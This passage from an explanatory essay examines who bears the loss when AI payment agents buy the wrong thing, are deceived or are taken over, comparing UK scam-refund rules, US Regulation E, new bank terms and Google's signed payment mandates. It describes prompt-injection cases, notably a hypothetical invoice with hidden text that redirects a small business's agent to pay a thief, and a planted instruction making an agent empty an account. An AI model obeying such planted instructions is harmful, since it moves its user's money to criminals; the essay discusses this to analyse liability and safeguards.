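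Fraud also seems to have fallen. Customers made about 15 percent fewer claims than in the previous year, and an independent review in July 2026 found that fraud was down by £73 million, as Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports. The regulator saw "no indication of people being significantly less cautious" now that they expected refunds, according to FStech's *PSR reveals 88% of money lost to APP scams reimbursed*. But Silvija Krupena of RedCompass Labs told CFOtech UK that Britain had built "an expensive refund machine" and that criminals were taking as much as before.

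The fall in claims counts against the second half of her complaint, though thieves still took nearly £200 million in scams that the rule covered. The rule may not have caused the whole fall, because the regulator had begun publishing each bank's fraud record a year earlier. This is still better evidence than the cash machines for the idea that banks take more care when they have to pay, because it compares the same country before and after a change with a known date.

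### Three ways an agent can lose money

An agent's payment is hard to classify because the user agreed to something, but not necessarily to that payment. This table gives the most likely answers when the user gave the agent access to the account or card.

| What happens | US debit card or bank transfer | US credit card | UK bank transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent buys the wrong thing | Authorised, no refund | Authorised, but the user may be able to dispute the purchase | Authorised, no refund because nobody committed fraud |
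| A thief deceives the agent | Probably authorised, no refund | Probably authorised, but refundable if the goods never arrive | Unsettled |
| A thief takes over the agent | Probably unauthorised, refund | Probably unauthorised, refund | Probably unauthorised, refund unless the user was grossly negligent |

Suppose a user wants a hotel in Portland, Maine, and the agent books a non-refundable room in Portland, Oregon. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that Regulation E presumes a transfer is authorised if the customer gave somebody the means to make payments, even if that person went beyond what the customer wanted. The rule fits the case of a nephew who borrows a customer's debit card to buy groceries and buys a television instead. The customer can tell the bank that the nephew no longer has permission, but that protects only later payments.

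Credit cards give customers slightly more protection. A copy of the briefing on Mondaq adds that cardholders can dispute a purchase they did not accept or that was not delivered as agreed. That would help if the hotel had no room, but it may not help if the agent booked a room in the wrong Portland, because the hotel supplied what the agent ordered. Consumers in the EU and Britain can return most online purchases within 14 days, but not flights or hotel rooms booked for particular dates.

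Lawyers disagree about how firmly American law puts this loss on the user. Goodwin considers the question between customer and bank largely settled in the bank's favour. Lande (2026) warns in *New Reg E Liability* that agents could dramatically increase what banks owe. Regulation E doesn't specify whether an agent counts as a person with authority to move money, and in November Chargeflow, which sells tools for handling payment disputes, found no federal rule or guidance on this. Goodwin's reading seems more likely to win, because the user chose to hand over access and the company behind the agent is a legal person even if the software isn't.

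In Britain, it is harder to say who bears the loss when a thief deceives an agent. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a London think tank, describes a hypothetical tiny business whose agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A thief emails an invoice with hidden text that gives new bank details, and the agent pays him. The bank can argue that the owner authorised the payment by agreeing in advance to let the agent pay invoices. The owner would then turn to the refund rule for scams, which covers very small businesses as well as consumers. But that rule requires the thief to have deceived "a consumer", so it may not cover a thief who deceived a program.

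The owner could therefore have neither protection, although a person fooled by the same invoice would probably get a refund, as would a person whose password was stolen. The owner can fairly reply that the thief deceived the business through its agent. The regulator could settle the matter by adding a sentence to the definition.

American users have no such refund rule, so how the agent pays matters more. If it buys shoes from a fake shop with a credit card, the user can dispute the charge when the shoes don't arrive. Money sent to the same thief by bank transfer is probably gone. OpenAI's dots can't make bank transfers unless the user takes over, so their payments are mostly of the better-protected kind.

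Users have the strongest claim to a refund when a thief takes over the agent. Someone who exploited the OpenClaw flaw described earlier could have used a bank website that the owner was still logged in to on their computer. The owner had given access to OpenClaw, not to the thief. Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who made it got access through fraud, and carelessness doesn't raise the limits on the customer's losses. A British bank, however, might argue that giving an agent a banking password was gross negligence.

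Refunds may depend on whether an agent was deceived or taken over, and the difference is small. If a planted instruction makes an agent empty an account, the bank will say that an authorised agent made a mistake, while the customer will say that a thief was controlling the agent remotely. Both descriptions are accurate, and no court seems to have chosen between them. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect lawsuits.

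### What the banks did in autumn 2026

Large American banks have set their own rules without waiting for the courts. Wells Fargo's new terms, which took effect on 24 November, treat anything an outside agent does with the customer's login as the customer's own act, "without further verification" (quoted in Faisal (2026), *Wells Fargo's New Rule*). Citi's terms do the same even if somebody hacks the agent, according to 송 (2026), *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*.

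These terms can't take away a consumer's rights under the 1978 act. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reports that Wells Fargo makes an exception for losses that consumer protection law covers. If a court decides that a hacked agent's payment was unauthorised, Citi will probably have to refund it despite its terms. But a customer who has read those terms may never ask for a refund, much as British customers gave up pursuing phantom withdrawals.

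Some banks also restricted the agents themselves. JPMorgan blocked those that log in with a customer's password, and PNC restricted their payments. Citi doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions, though customers can still share account information through approved services. Bank of America wants a person to approve any money leaving an account, and is limiting agents until it has settled who is liable for their payments, according to Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*.

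The banks are taking more care than Anderson's account of British banks would suggest. They may doubt that their terms will hold up in court. They also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Albu reports that lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle savings to accounts that pay more interest, which suggests that fraud is not their only concern.

PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, wants AI developers to bear losses too. He has a point, because developers such as OpenAI and Meta can make an agent harder to fool, while banks and customers can't. But these companies' terms of service leave them owing little. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that this was not the time for new laws on agents. Chargeflow reports that he also warned companies not to use agents to escape blame, and said that audit trails would show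 what had happened.

### What a signed record proves

Banks often don't have a record of what a shopper authorised an AI agent to spend, though they may see what the agent spent. Bankers discussed this problem in November, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

Google's Agent Payments Protocol tries to fill the gap with two signed records called mandates. If a user wants running shoes in size 9 for under $120, an Intent Mandate records those limits under a digital signature from the user's device. Once the agent finds a pair, a Cart Mandate records the exact shoes, price and shop. The law firm FBT Gibbons points out that these signatures also make it harder for a planted instruction to change the order on its way to the shop.

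The mandates are most useful before any money moves. If the agent tries to order boots for $180, the payment system can compare the order with the user's limits and refuse it. After a payment, the same record may help different people:

| Dispute | Whom the record helps |
|---|---|
| The agent ignored the size or price limit | The user, if somebody has promised to cover such mistakes |
| The user asked for "a nice present" and dislikes it | The shop and the bank |
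| The user signed a cart with unwanted insurance in it | The shop and the bank |
| A fake shop took $110 for shoes in size 9 | The bank, because every signature is valid |
| A thief controlled the agent but couldn't sign as the user | The user |

Proof that the agent broke its instructions has limited legal value by itself. Under Regulation E, a debit card customer generally bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority, even if the customer can prove exactly what went wrong. A user's signature on a complete shopping cart doesn't prove that they read it, and many people in Yan's experiment approved small purchases they had never asked for. Wagman (2026) makes the related point in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that permission to spend money doesn't give an agent permission to exercise judgment.

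A thief who controls the agent can't use a signing key that stays on the user's phone and needs a fingerprint. But if the agent can sign by itself, the thief can produce a perfect record of the user's consent, and the bank can reply much as British banks did when their computers showed the right card and PIN. Under British law, a bank's record that somebody used a card or login now isn't always enough to prove that the customer agreed. Users should also get their own copies of the mandates, so they don't have to depend on the other side's computers as Munden did.

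A spending limit limits the user's loss without any argument over evidence. If an agent's card has a limit of $100 a month, the user can lose at most $100 a month through it, even if the bank, the shop and the agent's maker all refuse to refund the money.

Companies can also promise more than the law requires. Evotek's *Who Is Liable When AI Goes Shopping?*, a weak source, reports that American Express has committed to cover mistaken purchases by agents registered with it. Similarly, around 2000, when many people were still afraid to type a card number into a website, Visa and Mastercard began waiving the $50 that American cardholders could owe for fraud. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, credits the 1978 limits on consumers' liability with giving people the confidence to pay electronically. In a survey by the payments company Worldpay, half of consumers said that fraud protection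 would make them trust agents' purchases more.

Visa or Mastercard will probably promise by the end of 2027 to refund American cardholders when an agent exceeds its recorded instructions. If Anderson was right that whoever pays for fraud will insist on controlling it, the promise will cover only registered agents. A promise that also covered agents using a borrowed password would be evidence against his claim. If neither network makes such a promise by then, users will still be paying for mistakes that only the makers of agents can prevent.
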